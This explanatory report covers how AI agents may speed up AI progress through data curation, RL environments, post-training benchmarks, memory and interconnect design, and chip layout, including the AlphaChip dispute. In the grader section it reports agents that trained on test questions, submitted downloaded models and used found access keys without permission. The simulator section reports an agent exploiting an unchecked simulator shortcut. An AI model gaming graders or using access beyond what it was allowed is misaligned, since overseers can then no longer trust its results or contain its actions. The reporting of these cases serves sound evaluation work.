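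The agents rarely failed to run an experiment, but in a typical session only two of the ten attempts tried a new kind of rule. Most of the others adjusted how many examples came from each source. Optional reading on other methods didn't change this, much as reference material didn't help Amazon's kernel agents. Requiring the agents to cite, implement and adapt a published method in every attempt did help. Under that requirement, an agent combined two ideas, keeping the examples the model found hardest and discarding those that looked like noise. The result beat the published methods with a tenth of their data. In longer sessions, scores were still rising after 50 attempts.

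A company can't test every pretraining data mixture on a full-sized model, so it trains small models on each and hopes that the ranking holds at full size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that slight changes to the training settings could reverse the ranking, since each data set has its own best settings. The paper proposes training the small models with a very low learning rate. Across 23 data recipes, this gave rankings that agreed closely with those from larger, properly tuned models. If the method holds up at frontier scale, an agent could test data choices with less compute than new architectures.

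Whether filtering training data helps can depend on the size of the model. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of different sizes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the tokens. A 15-million-parameter model did better with most of the filters, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered text after enough passes through it. Large models could even learn something from documents whose words were in random order.

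Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the whole 240-trillion-token pool could beat training on a standard filtered version once compute reaches about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is nearly 3,000 times the training run in the earlier example, or about six years away if training compute keeps growing fourfold a year. Until then, a good filter saves a lot of compute. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) distinguishes data that gets a model to the same quality sooner from data that makes it better however long it trains. Both raise effective compute today, but the gain from the first kind shrinks as developers get more chips.

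Developers can use a better data filter or mixture in the next pretraining run, or change the mixture partway through a run. In fine-tuning, they can put an improvement to use within hours.

### Writing and rephrasing text

A model can also turn poor text into better text. The usual process for pretraining data is:

1. The developer takes a web page that contains useful information but is badly written or full of clutter.
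2. A language model rewrites it, for example as a textbook passage or as questions and answers.
3. Filters remove copies, broken output and text that has drifted too far from the original.
4. The developer mixes the new text with ordinary web text, trains small models on several mixtures and compares their scores.

The original page supplies most of the facts, so the model that rewrites it can be small. Suppose a 3-billion-parameter model reads a trillion tokens and writes a trillion. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Training a trillion-parameter model on the new text takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 500 times as much. Writing text uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of training's utilisation, the rewriting would add only 2% to the chip time.

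The data company DatologyAI tested this approach in *BeyondWeb* (2025). Models trained on its rephrased text reached the same performance up to 7.7 times as fast as models trained on open web data, and up to 2.7 times as fast as models trained on NVIDIA's synthetic data. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb also beat an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens from Cosmopedia, an older synthetic data set. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it had a reason to choose favourable comparisons. Frontier developers already use data much better than raw web text, so the 2.7× figure is more relevant to them. Even that speedup would equal about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress if it carried over to the largest models.

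Synthetic text matters at least as much after pretraining as during it. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern post-training as many rounds of training on a model's own new answers, scored by a reward model or an AI judge. The developer can use a new batch of answers in the next round.

### Building environments

Reinforcement learning uses tasks instead of the documents used in pretraining, and Hall points out that no archive of ready-made tasks exists. An environment needs a world the model can act in, such as a computer with a program installed, and tools for acting in it. It also needs an instruction that states the goal and a grader that checks whether the model achieved it. The model must be able to attempt the task thousands of times from exactly the same starting point.

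Software comes closest to supplying all of this, because programmers already record changes, describe bugs and write tests. Even so, most of the raw material is unusable. SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, started with about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 Python projects. Only 11,407 had both a clear description of the problem and a changed test that could serve as a grader. About 80% of those wouldn't run, which left 2,294 tasks.

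OpenAI then hired 93 experienced developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. They marked more than two thirds for removal because of vague instructions, unfair tests or other faults. A later audit found that about a sixth of the 500 tasks OpenAI kept were also broken. Hall compares the work to manufacturing because some of the information a task needs may never have been written down.

Models can avoid much of this waste by working backwards. In *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang, Lieret and colleagues started with programs that already passed their tests. Their system introduced bugs, many of them written by a language model, and kept those that made at least one test fail. A model then wrote a description of each problem. Because the programs and tests already existed, far fewer attempts were wasted. The team produced 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. They then fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter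 model on a stronger model's successful attempts, and it solved 40.2% of OpenAI's reviewed tasks, a record for open models at the time. Because the smaller model learned by imitation, the experiment doesn't show how much it would have learned from the tasks by trial and error.

New environments can reach a model very quickly because a developer can add them to a reinforcement learning run that is already under way. Companies keep them private because they are valuable. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, reports that very little high-quality reinforcement learning data is public and that some new AI companies buy closed data sets from brokers. This makes it hard for outsiders to measure the scale inside leading companies, and public hints of it, such as the workshop account in Toner and colleagues' report, are rare.

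### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can do all the training work that follows pretraining, including finding or writing the data. Each agent got a small pretrained model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip, but no starter code or training data. It could use any method except training on the test questions or submitting a different model. The benchmark pairs four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with seven tests, for 28 combinations.

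In one example of this work, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a 4-billion-parameter Google model to write code. It found a public data set, wrote a filter to remove anything resembling the test questions, and began training on about 203,000 examples. After nearly six hours, the run hit a time limit with 38% of the training done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, tried again, fixed a problem with a missing file, and finished with a final round on 30,000 examples. The model's score rose from 0% to 37%.

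In March 2026, the best agent on *PostTrainBench* averaged 23.2%. The official versions of the same models, which their makers had trained to follow instructions, averaged 51.1%, and the versions without that training averaged 7.5%. A later conference version of the paper gives 27.9% for the best agent. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2% for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system, which runs on the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

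| Test | Before training | Opus 4.6 agent, March | TrainExplorer, November | Official version | Share of the gap TrainExplorer closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 | 108% |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 | 87% |
| Graduate science questions | 8.5 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 | 84% |
| Writing code | 12.8 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 | 79% |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 | 63% |
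| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 | 49% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 | 35% |

The overall average is easier to interpret than it looks. Rank and colleagues give each test a weight of 1 ÷ (official score − untrained score), scaled so that the weights add up to 1. With those weights, the share of the overall gap that an agent closes is simply the average of the last column:

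(39.0 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) ≈ 72%

The best agent in March closed 36% of the gap, so the share doubled in eight months. GPT-6 Astra isn't in the November comparison, and agents built on it may already do better.

Two features of the benchmark make the agents look better than they are. Part of the gain comes from teaching a model to answer in the required format, as shown by the untrained models' average of 18.1% when they see a few worked examples first. An agent also trains a separate model for each test, while the official versions have to work well for general use. However, an agent has only ten chip-hours, while official training takes thousands.

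The TrainExplorer results also show how much the organisation of the search matters. The same GLM-5.2 model scored 31.7% in Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, and 39.0% in TrainExplorer. TrainExplorer first selects possible methods from a library of more than 300 papers, then changes only one part of the data or training in each experiment, so that any improvement can be traced to that change. It switched to a different training strategy in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that agents tend to stay with their first idea unless they are forced to change.

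Better tools for making data seem to help too. GLM-4.7, an older model, scored 7.5% in a basic coding agent, no better than no training. With ANDES, a tool for generating training examples, it scored 33.4%. The results come from different teams, so ANDES may not explain the whole difference, but that difference is far larger than the gap between most successive models.

### Why data gains are easy to miss

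Data work fits the conditions for early automation quite well. Much of it is reading examples, writing filters, repairing broken tasks and checking answers. OpenAI needed 93 developers to do this for fewer than two thousand tasks. Models are already good at reading and coding, and they can work on thousands of documents or tasks at once. Unlike a large training experiment, a data project moves faster with more agents.

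These gains are hard to see in the usual statistics. Ho and colleagues' method, for example, counts the tokens in a training set but doesn't measure their quality. If better filtering lets a developer reach the same loss with half the tokens, the method counts the saving as algorithmic progress. Part of the roughly threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency therefore comes from better data, but the estimates can't show how much. The estimates also leave out almost all gains from better environments, because reinforcement learning aims to improve a model's performance on tasks and may not lower its pretraining loss.

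Some of the gains could feed directly back into AI research, because a company that builds training environments for research tasks improves the agents that will build the next environments. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that companies can easily generate graded examples of many things researchers spend time on, such as turning instructions into code, running experiments and spotting suspicious results. They can also record their own researchers at work and train models to imitate them.

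### Model collapse

Training on a model's own output can erase information, starting with rare facts and unusual styles. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of a million, and a model that imitates its training data perfectly writes a million new documents. The chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If none does, a model trained only on the new documents can't recover the fact. The losses grow with each generation trained this way.

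In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output and repeated the process. After several generations, the models were producing nonsense. When they kept 10% of the original data in every generation, the models got only slightly worse.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't throw away their old data. In their experiments, models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not when it was added to a growing collection that included the original text. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could prove why. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after *n* generations the error is *n* times as large. With accumulation,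 the newest output is only 1/*n* of the collection and its contribution to the error shrinks with the square of that share:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

However many generations follow, the error never exceeds 1.64 times its original level.

Language models are far more complicated than linear regression, and the result shows only that accumulated synthetic data needn't cause collapse, not that it improves a model. But the methods that work in practice are safer than those in the collapse experiments. Rephrasing starts from a real document, and an environment's grader rejects wrong answers, so both add information the model didn't supply. The remaining risk is a gradual loss of variety that average test scores don't detect.

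### What the grader can't check

A reinforcement learning environment needs a sound grader, because a flawed one rewards the model for exploiting the flaw. Training then strengthens the habit, and the model may carry it over to other tasks. The damage from a flawed test in kernel search is easier to undo, because engineers can delete the bad kernel it lets through. A company that generates thousands of environments can't have people examine each one as closely as OpenAI's developers examined theirs, and even those developers missed faults.

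Agents can also cheat while preparing the data. Some of Rank and colleagues' agents trained on test questions or downloaded a finished model instead of training their own. Others found access keys for commercial AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. A language model checked each run for forbidden data and substituted models, and flagged runs received the untrained model's score. Developers can add hidden tests, restrict what agents can reach and inspect a sample by hand, but each of these measures uses up some of the time that automation saves.

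Many valuable skills have no reliable grader. TrainExplorer's results partly support the worry that gains will stay confined to checkable tasks, since the system closed only about half the gap in creative writing. But it did worst in competition mathematics, where answers are easy to check, probably because the problems are hard for such small models however good the data is. AI judges can extend training to writing and advice, but they also train models to produce whatever the judge rates highly.

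In AI research, a computer can grade whether code runs, whether an experiment finished or whether an agent found a planted bug. But the large training runs that show whether an idea was worth pursuing are too rare to supply many training examples. Better data should therefore improve agents' engineering sooner than their judgement about which ideas will scale.

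## Memory and interconnect design

AI agents work by generating text, and a chip's speed at this depends mainly on its memory and its links to other chips. Engineers can improve both within weeks by writing better software for existing machines, while developing new hardware takes years.

### Why chips wait for data

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes two phases in running a language model, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It uses each parameter for many tokens after loading it, so arithmetic usually limits the speed. During decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time and has to read the parameters again for each token.

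Take a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters on a single B200, whose memory delivers 8 trillion bytes per second. The minimum time for one token is:

**70 billion bytes ÷ 8 trillion bytes per second ≈ 8.8 milliseconds**

The arithmetic takes two operations per parameter, or about 0.14 milliseconds at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 98% of the time. One user can't get more than about 114 tokens per second, however fast those circuits are.

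Serving many users together helps, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. With about 62 users, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the parameters. But the chip also keeps a KV cache for each conversation, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. If each user's cache is a billion bytes, 62 users add 62 billion bytes to read for every token, which almost doubles the reading time.

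Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

### Splitting a model across chips

Eight chips can each hold an eighth of the model and read their parts at the same time, which cuts the reading time to 1.1 milliseconds. But each chip then has only part of every result, so the chips have to combine these parts before continuing.

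Engineers call these exchanges collective communication. *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main types. In an AllReduce, the chips add up their partial results and every chip receives the total. In an AllGather, every chip receives all the pieces. In an AlltoAll, each chip sends different data to each of the others, which suits mixture-of-experts models because different tokens need different experts.

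These exchanges are often small, so the delay in starting each one matters more than the bandwidth of the link. Sankaralingam (2026), in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, quotes a delay of about 10 microseconds on real systems. If the example model has 80 layers and needs two exchanges in each, that adds 1.6 milliseconds per token:

| Change to the eight-chip system | Reading | Exchanges | Total |
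|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 ms | 1.6 ms | 2.7 ms |
| Memory twice as fast | 0.55 ms | 1.6 ms | 2.1 ms |
| Exchanges twice as fast | 1.1 ms | 0.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

Eight chips produce tokens only about 3.2 times as fast as one. In this example, halving the exchange delay speeds up token production more than doubling the memory bandwidth, and engineers may be able to achieve part of that delay reduction in software.

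### Gains from software alone

Developers can choose how to divide a model without changing any hardware. They can put different layers on different chips, split each matrix across chips, or give each chip a full copy of the model and a different batch of work. They can also run prefill and decode on separate servers, as many now do, though the prefill server then has to send the KV cache to the decode server.

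Agents have started to improve how kernels exchange data. Usually a server's ordinary processor starts each exchange, while the AI chips wait. Newer NVIDIA software lets a kernel start an exchange while it is still calculating, but it takes an expert to use this without making the chips wait for each other forever. *CUCo* (Varadharajan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to agents in two stages. The first stage rewrites a working program so that the kernels start the exchanges, aiming only for correct answers. The second runs an evolutionary search for faster versions. Without the first stage, more than a quarter of the search went on programs that failed to compile or got stuck.

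The resulting programs ran up to 1.57 times as fast as the originals on four tasks, for less than $10 per task in model fees. On a mixture-of-experts layer from DeepSeek-V3, the agents' version was 12% faster than the usual way of using DeepEP, a library written by experts. The agents' version sent tokens to other chips while each chip worked on the tokens it already had. A whole model would gain less, especially if it spends most of its time on arithmetic.

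Software can also make better use of the memory a chip already has. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta adapted recommendation models to AMD's MI350X chip, which has 1.6 times as much high-bandwidth memory as NVIDIA's B200. The team redesigned parts of the models to suit the chip and used agents to help convert NVIDIA code. Training ran up to 1.5 times as fast as with a direct conversion. People and agents shared the work, so automation accounts for only part of that gain.

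Changes like these need testing and a software update, so they can reach a running cluster within weeks.

### Gains that need new hardware

Faster memory takes much longer. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Ma and Patterson list its generations and the NVIDIA chips that use them. The last two columns here follow from their figures:

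| Memory | Year introduced | NVIDIA chip | Bandwidth per stack | Stacks | Maximum bandwidth | Time to read 70 billion bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | V100 | 307 GB/s | 4 | 1.2 TB/s | 57 ms |
| HBM2E | 2019 | A100 | 461 GB/s | 5 | 2.3 TB/s | 30 ms |
| HBM3 | 2022 | H100 | 819 GB/s | 5 | 4.1 TB/s | 17 ms |
| HBM3E | 2023 | B100 | 1,254 GB/s | 8 | 10.0 TB/s | 7 ms |
| HBM4 | 2026 | R100 | 2,048 GB/s | 8 | 16.4 TB/s | 4 ms |

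(Finished chips often run their memory below the maximum, and the older ones couldn't hold a model this large.)

Bandwidth grew about 13-fold in ten years, or 1.3× a year. The gains came in four jumps, an average of two and a half years apart. A better memory arrangement has to wait for the next jump, as do changes to on-chip storage and to the switches and cables that determine the network's shape.

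### How automated design search works

Engineers call the search for better hardware design-space exploration. It usually goes like this:

1. Engineers list the parameters, such as the number of processing units, the size of each on-chip memory and the type of network. They also set limits on chip area, power or cost.
2. They choose the workloads that the hardware should run well.
3. A search program or an agent proposes a design within the limits.
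4. A simulator estimates how fast the design would run and how much energy it would use. The simplest simulators apply the roofline model, while detailed ones follow a program instruction by instruction.
5. The searcher uses the result to choose the next design, and repeats this until it runs out of time or stops improving.
6. Engineers test the best few designs in a slower, more detailed model.

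Google researchers used automated search to improve accelerator designs before language models were used for this work. In *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators*, Zhang, Huda and colleagues (2021) searched over circuits, scheduling and compiler choices together. Designs specialized for a single workload averaged 3.7 times the performance per watt of Google's TPU-v3 chip. A design for a whole suite of workloads reached 2.4 times, about a third less than the specialized designs.

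The newest systems put an agent in charge of steps 3 and 5. In *AgentDSE* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes a hypothesis about what is slowing the design, changes the design, runs the simulator and records what it learned. It matched or beat an earlier search method on 22 of 24 layers from an image-recognition model. It needed about 31 simulator runs per layer, while the earlier method needed about 1,125. When both methods had to find one chip design for all the layers, the agent's best designs had a 13% lower product of energy use and running time.

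*Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo, 2026) tests whether such agents reason about hardware or just search well. An agent adjusted 15 parameters of an AI chip to speed up nine matrix multiplications. It saw the parameters' real names in some runs and only anonymous numbers in others. With the names, its designs were 12.3% faster on average and took 70% fewer simulator runs to find. But when a second agent criticised each version's choices, the best design found without names came within 0.8% of the best found with them. Knowledge of hardware seems to help, though five or six runs of each version are too few to be sure.

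The best design in that study took 5.4% less time than a simulated NVIDIA H200, but the H200 has to handle many kinds of work, while the agent's design only had to run nine operations. Sharan and colleagues also fixed the memory bandwidth at 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so the agent couldn't relieve the main bottleneck in decode. When the critic suggested raising the bandwidth, the agent replied that it wasn't an available setting.

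Agents can also invent new rules for hardware to follow. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design rules for what a processor should discard when its on-chip cache is full. In two days, it found a rule that ran recorded Google workloads 5.3% faster in simulation than the previous best rule. On an older and heavily studied set of programs, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. The team estimates that this was three to five times as fast as human researchers. The tests simulated ordinary processors, so they are better evidence about the method than about AI chips.

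It also shows how slow step 6 can be. A full simulation of one program could take more than 12 hours, over 1,600 times as long as the 26-second kernel test in the earlier example. ArchAgent therefore searched with runs a tenth as long, and some rules that did well in the short runs did worse in the long ones.

Another system with the same name, described in *ArchAgent* (Emani and Manjusha, 2026), designs whole clusters. Its agents combined chips, memory and networks for a mixture of AI and scientific computing within a one-megawatt power limit. The best design scored 1.93 times as high as a cluster of NVIDIA H100s. Part of that gain came from choosing newer B200s, and a random search reached 1.51, more than half of the gain, without an agent. The 1.93 score came from a single run. Two shorter runs averaged 1.71, and runs with a weaker language model averaged 0.87, worse than the H100 cluster.

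### Did human architects miss the obvious?

Sankaralingam, a researcher at NVIDIA, thinks these systems are only an early step. The paper argues that human architects explore too few designs, and that automated "idea factories" would find opportunities the whole industry missed for years.

The main example is the difference between prefill and decode. Roofline reasoning shows that they need different hardware, yet every major chip company kept selling one design for both. Sankaralingam cites a 2024 paper, *Splitwise*, for the claim that mixed designs could deliver 1.8 to 2.5 times the throughput. In Sankaralingam's account, academics missed the opportunity because they lacked data on real workloads and had more to gain from clever mechanisms. Companies had the data, but they had long design cycles and good reasons to sell a single product. Sankaralingam names collective communication as a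 second missed opportunity but doesn't analyze it in detail.

An idea factory would consider 10,000 designs a week. Quick checks of their logic would leave 2,000, and AI reviewers would cut those to 500. About 100 would go through mathematical performance models, 20 through purpose-built simulators and five through established ones. One or two would move towards production.

Some of the criticism of human architects is hindsight. They could have worked out what decode requires soon after the Transformer appeared in 2017, but there was not yet demand for a chip designed for it. Ma and Patterson note that before large language models, data centres usually ran a trained model on one chip. An architect who proposed a decode chip in 2019 would have been betting that companies would soon serve huge text-generating models to millions of people.

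Early bets on unusual memory could also go wrong. About a decade ago, Cerebras and Groq designed chips that relied entirely on fast on-chip memory. Language models soon outgrew it, and both companies had to add external memory. Automated research might well have recommended the same design then. The case for it is stronger after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when the demand was clear and a faster design process could have responded sooner.

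Sankaralingam's experiments don't test whether AI would have spotted the missed opportunity, because the system started with a problem that human researchers had already identified. Sankaralingam argues that finding the right problem is the hard part. One language model extracted the problem from the opening pages of a recent research paper, a second proposed solutions and a third judged them. Sankaralingam reports a 95% success rate but gives inconsistent details, with 32% of proposals matching the published solution across 165 runs in one passage and 48% across 475 runs in another. The experiments also never measure whether the designs are two to three times better than human ones, as the introduction promises.

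Sankaralingam is more cautious on the blog Computer Architecture Today, calling the argument a hypothesis that other researchers need to test. Sankaralingam also says that evaluation and data from chips in use now limit progress more than ideas do. The other studies support this second claim well.

### How far to trust a simulator

A search over thousands of designs tends to select ones whose speed the simulator overestimates. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally fast, and the simulator's estimate for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10%. The best-looking design will typically appear about 32% faster than it is. Step 6 matters because a second check with different errors would expose most of that false gain.

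Errors of this size are realistic. *C2C-Explorer* (2026), a tool for designing links between chips, has a stated error of up to 9%. One of the models that Sankaralingam would use for early screening had an average error of 14% even after its developers added measured delays. Comparisons between similar designs are more reliable than these figures suggest, because many errors affect both designs equally. Even so, a predicted gain of 5% needs checking in a more accurate model or on real hardware.

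Agents also exploit systematic errors in simulators. In an early experiment, ArchAgent found a rule that appeared to beat the best human design by 3–4%. The rule used a shortcut for writing data that the simulator didn't support, and the check that should have blocked it had been switched off to save time. Data that took the shortcut vanished, which left less work for the memory. A real processor would have lost the data, but the simulator measured only speed and couldn't detect wrong answers. Engineers caught the problem when they reviewed the rule.

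The cluster-design system's simulator ignores congestion inside network switches and the time needed to move the KV cache from prefill to decode servers, both of which matter directly for language models. These omissions could make designs that split the work among many specialised machines look better than they are, and the agents chose a design of this kind.

### Where there is room to improve

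Ma and Patterson argue that chip designers should put less effort into arithmetic for decode and more into memory and network delay. They propose four directions:

| Direction | Possible gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks of flash memory beside the processor | About 10 times the capacity, with read bandwidth similar to HBM | Each read starts slowly, and repeated writing wears flash out |
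| Processors close to the memory, on separate pieces of silicon | 2–5 times the bandwidth per watt | Software has to divide the model among them |
| Memory and processor stacked vertically | 2–3 times less power at the same bandwidth, or more bandwidth with a custom design | Heat is harder to remove |
| Networks with shorter delays | Faster exchanges between chips | Some layouts sacrifice bandwidth |

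A model with a trillion one-byte parameters would fill 21 stacks of HBM4, at 48 billion bytes each, but only two stacks of the proposed flash. A smaller system could then hold the model, with fewer exchanges between chips. Flash couldn't replace all the HBM, because the KV cache changes with every token.

These gains are far larger than the few percent that agents have found by adjusting existing designs. Agents could help work out how much flash a system should have, or how to divide a model between two kinds of memory. But Wang and colleagues say they have tested their agent only on problems where human designers already have good rules of thumb. Someone also has to develop and manufacture the new memory, which can't be done in a simulator.

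### The memory shortage

Even an excellent chip design needs memory that its maker can buy. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per byte of capacity and per unit of bandwidth. Ordinary memory got cheaper over roughly the same period, before prices of all types of memory surged in 2026. SK Hynix, one of the main manufacturers, expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Evertiq reports that long-term contracts already cover more than half of the company's production capacity for 2027 and 2028 (*SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026).

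Suppose a chip company can buy eight million stacks of HBM. It can make a million chips with eight stacks each, or half a million with 16 each. The second design has twice the bandwidth per chip, but the total bandwidth is the same. While stacks remain scarce, a new design increases the total work the chips can do only if it gets more work out of each stack, for example by keeping more data on the processor or sharing each read among more users.

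## Chip layout and circuit design

Google sent its first AI-made chip layouts to the factory in August 2020, years before language models could write useful kernels. Chip design is therefore one of the oldest examples of AI improving the hardware it runs on, but its gains also take the longest to arrive.

### From an idea to a working chip

A new AI chip goes through roughly these stages, some of which overlap:

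1. Architects choose the chip's arithmetic units, memory and connections.
2. Engineers describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog, which specifies what each part does on every tick of the chip's clock.
3. Software turns the description into a netlist, a list of components and the connections between them.
4. Engineers decide where each component goes on the silicon and how the wires run. The large components, such as blocks of memory, are called macros. Millions of tiny logic gates, called standard cells, fill the space between them.
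5. Other engineers verify that the circuits do what the architects intended and that signals arrive on time.
6. The company sends the finished design to the factory, a milestone called tape-out, and the factory builds the chip layer by layer.
7. Engineers test the first chips and fix any problems. The factory then makes the chip in volume, and data centres install it.

Arranging a chip's components alone takes engineers months, according to Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. OpenAI developed its first chip in nine months, which Shilov (2026) calls ultra-fast in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*.

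Suppose an AI system finds a better layout on 5 December 2026, for a chip that is nearly ready for tape-out. The durations here are illustrative:

| Stage | Time | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Update and verify the design, then tape out | 3 months | March 2027 |
| Manufacture the first chips | 4 months | July 2027 |
| Test them and fix problems | 3 months | October 2027 |
| Manufacture in volume | 4 months | February 2028 |
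| Install the chips and adapt the software | 2 months | April 2028 |

Chips with the new layout first run AI research in April 2028, 16 months after the layout was discovered. A kernel discovered on the same day as the layout could be in use within a week.

The wait is longer if a chip has just gone to the factory (taped out), because the new layout then has to go into the next chip. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), three generations of Google's TPU chips taped out 13 months apart, in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022. At that pace, a chip with a layout that just missed one tape-out would first run AI research in February 2029. Trillium, the chip that taped out in October 2022, was still Google's latest public TPU in November 2024.

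### How AlphaChip works

Google's AlphaChip treats the placement of macros as a game in which each move puts one macro on the board:

1. Software divides part of the chip into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters.
2. A neural network, called the policy, looks at the netlist and the macros already on the grid, and chooses a position for the next macro.
3. Once all the macros are in place, a simpler program arranges the clusters around them, treating the wires as springs.
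4. The software scores the layout, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to favour moves that led to good scores.

The score is a cost, so lower is better. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, give the formula:

**cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion**

The software estimates the wire length of each connection as the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around its endpoints. If the endpoints are at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. The software averages these lengths and scales them to the size of the chip. Density measures how full the most crowded tenth of the grid is, and congestion measures how crowded the wiring is in the worst places. The cost is the wire length score plus half the density score and half the congestion score, so a layout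 that scores 0.12 for wire length, 0.80 for density and 0.85 for congestion has a cost of 0.12 + 0.40 + 0.425 = 0.945.

AlphaChip calculates this cost because producing a complete layout with commercial software after every game would take far too long. But the policy gets no score until it has placed the last macro, which makes it hard to tell which moves were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many attempts to learn.

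Google's remedy is to pretrain the policy on other parts of chips before it starts on a new one. Goldie and colleagues report that on Ariane, a public processor design, a policy without pretraining needed 48 hours to get close to what a pretrained one achieved in six.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Mirhoseini and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that their method took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers in power use, performance and area. They had pretrained the policy on 20 TPU blocks (sections of the chip) and gave results for five others.

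Cheng and colleagues tested AlphaChip on three public designs, each in two manufacturing technologies. They compared it with simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that moves and swaps components at random and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Annealing's layouts scored best in four of the six cases, and AlphaChip's in the other two. On the larger designs, human experts produced better finished layouts than AlphaChip did. AlphaChip's wires were up to 10% shorter when commercial software had already suggested positions for the components.

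*Nature* added a warning to the paper in September 2023 and began an investigation. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, had posted a critique that June, which he published in November 2024 as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. Markov objected that the six-hour figure left out pretraining, and that a system that places macros one at a time can't correct an early mistake, but annealing can. The system's objective also leaves out signal timing, so Markov argued that the reported timing gains may have come from later steps by other software.

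Markov also repeated allegations of research fraud, which Goldie and colleagues reject. They say Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and co-wrote one of the critical studies that the article reviewed.

In September 2024, *Nature* removed its warning and published an addendum by the original authors. At the same time, Google released a pretrained model and named the method AlphaChip, as Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes. Markov was dissatisfied because the addendum's new results covered only one more private TPU block and Google didn't release the data behind the pretrained model.

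Goldie and colleagues published their reply to the critics that November. Cheng and colleagues responded in late 2025 with new experiments, in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*:

| Issue | Objection to the 2023 tests | What Cheng and colleagues did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | They used none | Tested Google's pretrained model and also pretrained their own |
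| Computation | 26 programs collected experience, against 512 at Google, and some training stopped too early | Used 256 programs and trained for up to twice as long as Google's instructions suggest |
| Starting positions | Piling all the components in one spot produced faulty clusters, and Google's own test without starting positions showed no loss | Found that starting positions now made little difference |
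| Test chips | They used older 45 nm and 12 nm technology, while Google's chips were at 7 nm or below | Added 7 nm designs |

The main result didn't change. Annealing had the lowest placement cost in six of nine cases, and human experts beat pretrained AlphaChip in five of the six cases with larger designs. To lay out one processor, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with 900 for annealing and fewer than three for a commercial tool. AlphaChip did beat annealing on one measure of signal timing in six of the nine cases. Pretraining helped on the largest design, where a policy without it never learned to place the 532 macros, but it didn't make training noticeably faster on the smaller Ariane design.

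Google's strongest evidence comes from its own chips. In a blind study in May 2020, engineers ranked layouts for 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip came first most often, followed by human experts. It beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google then used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its next TPU, 15 in the one after and 25 in Trillium. Google is unlikely to have put poor layouts in such an expensive product just to support a research paper, but its use of them doesn't prove that AlphaChip beat the best alternatives available in later years.

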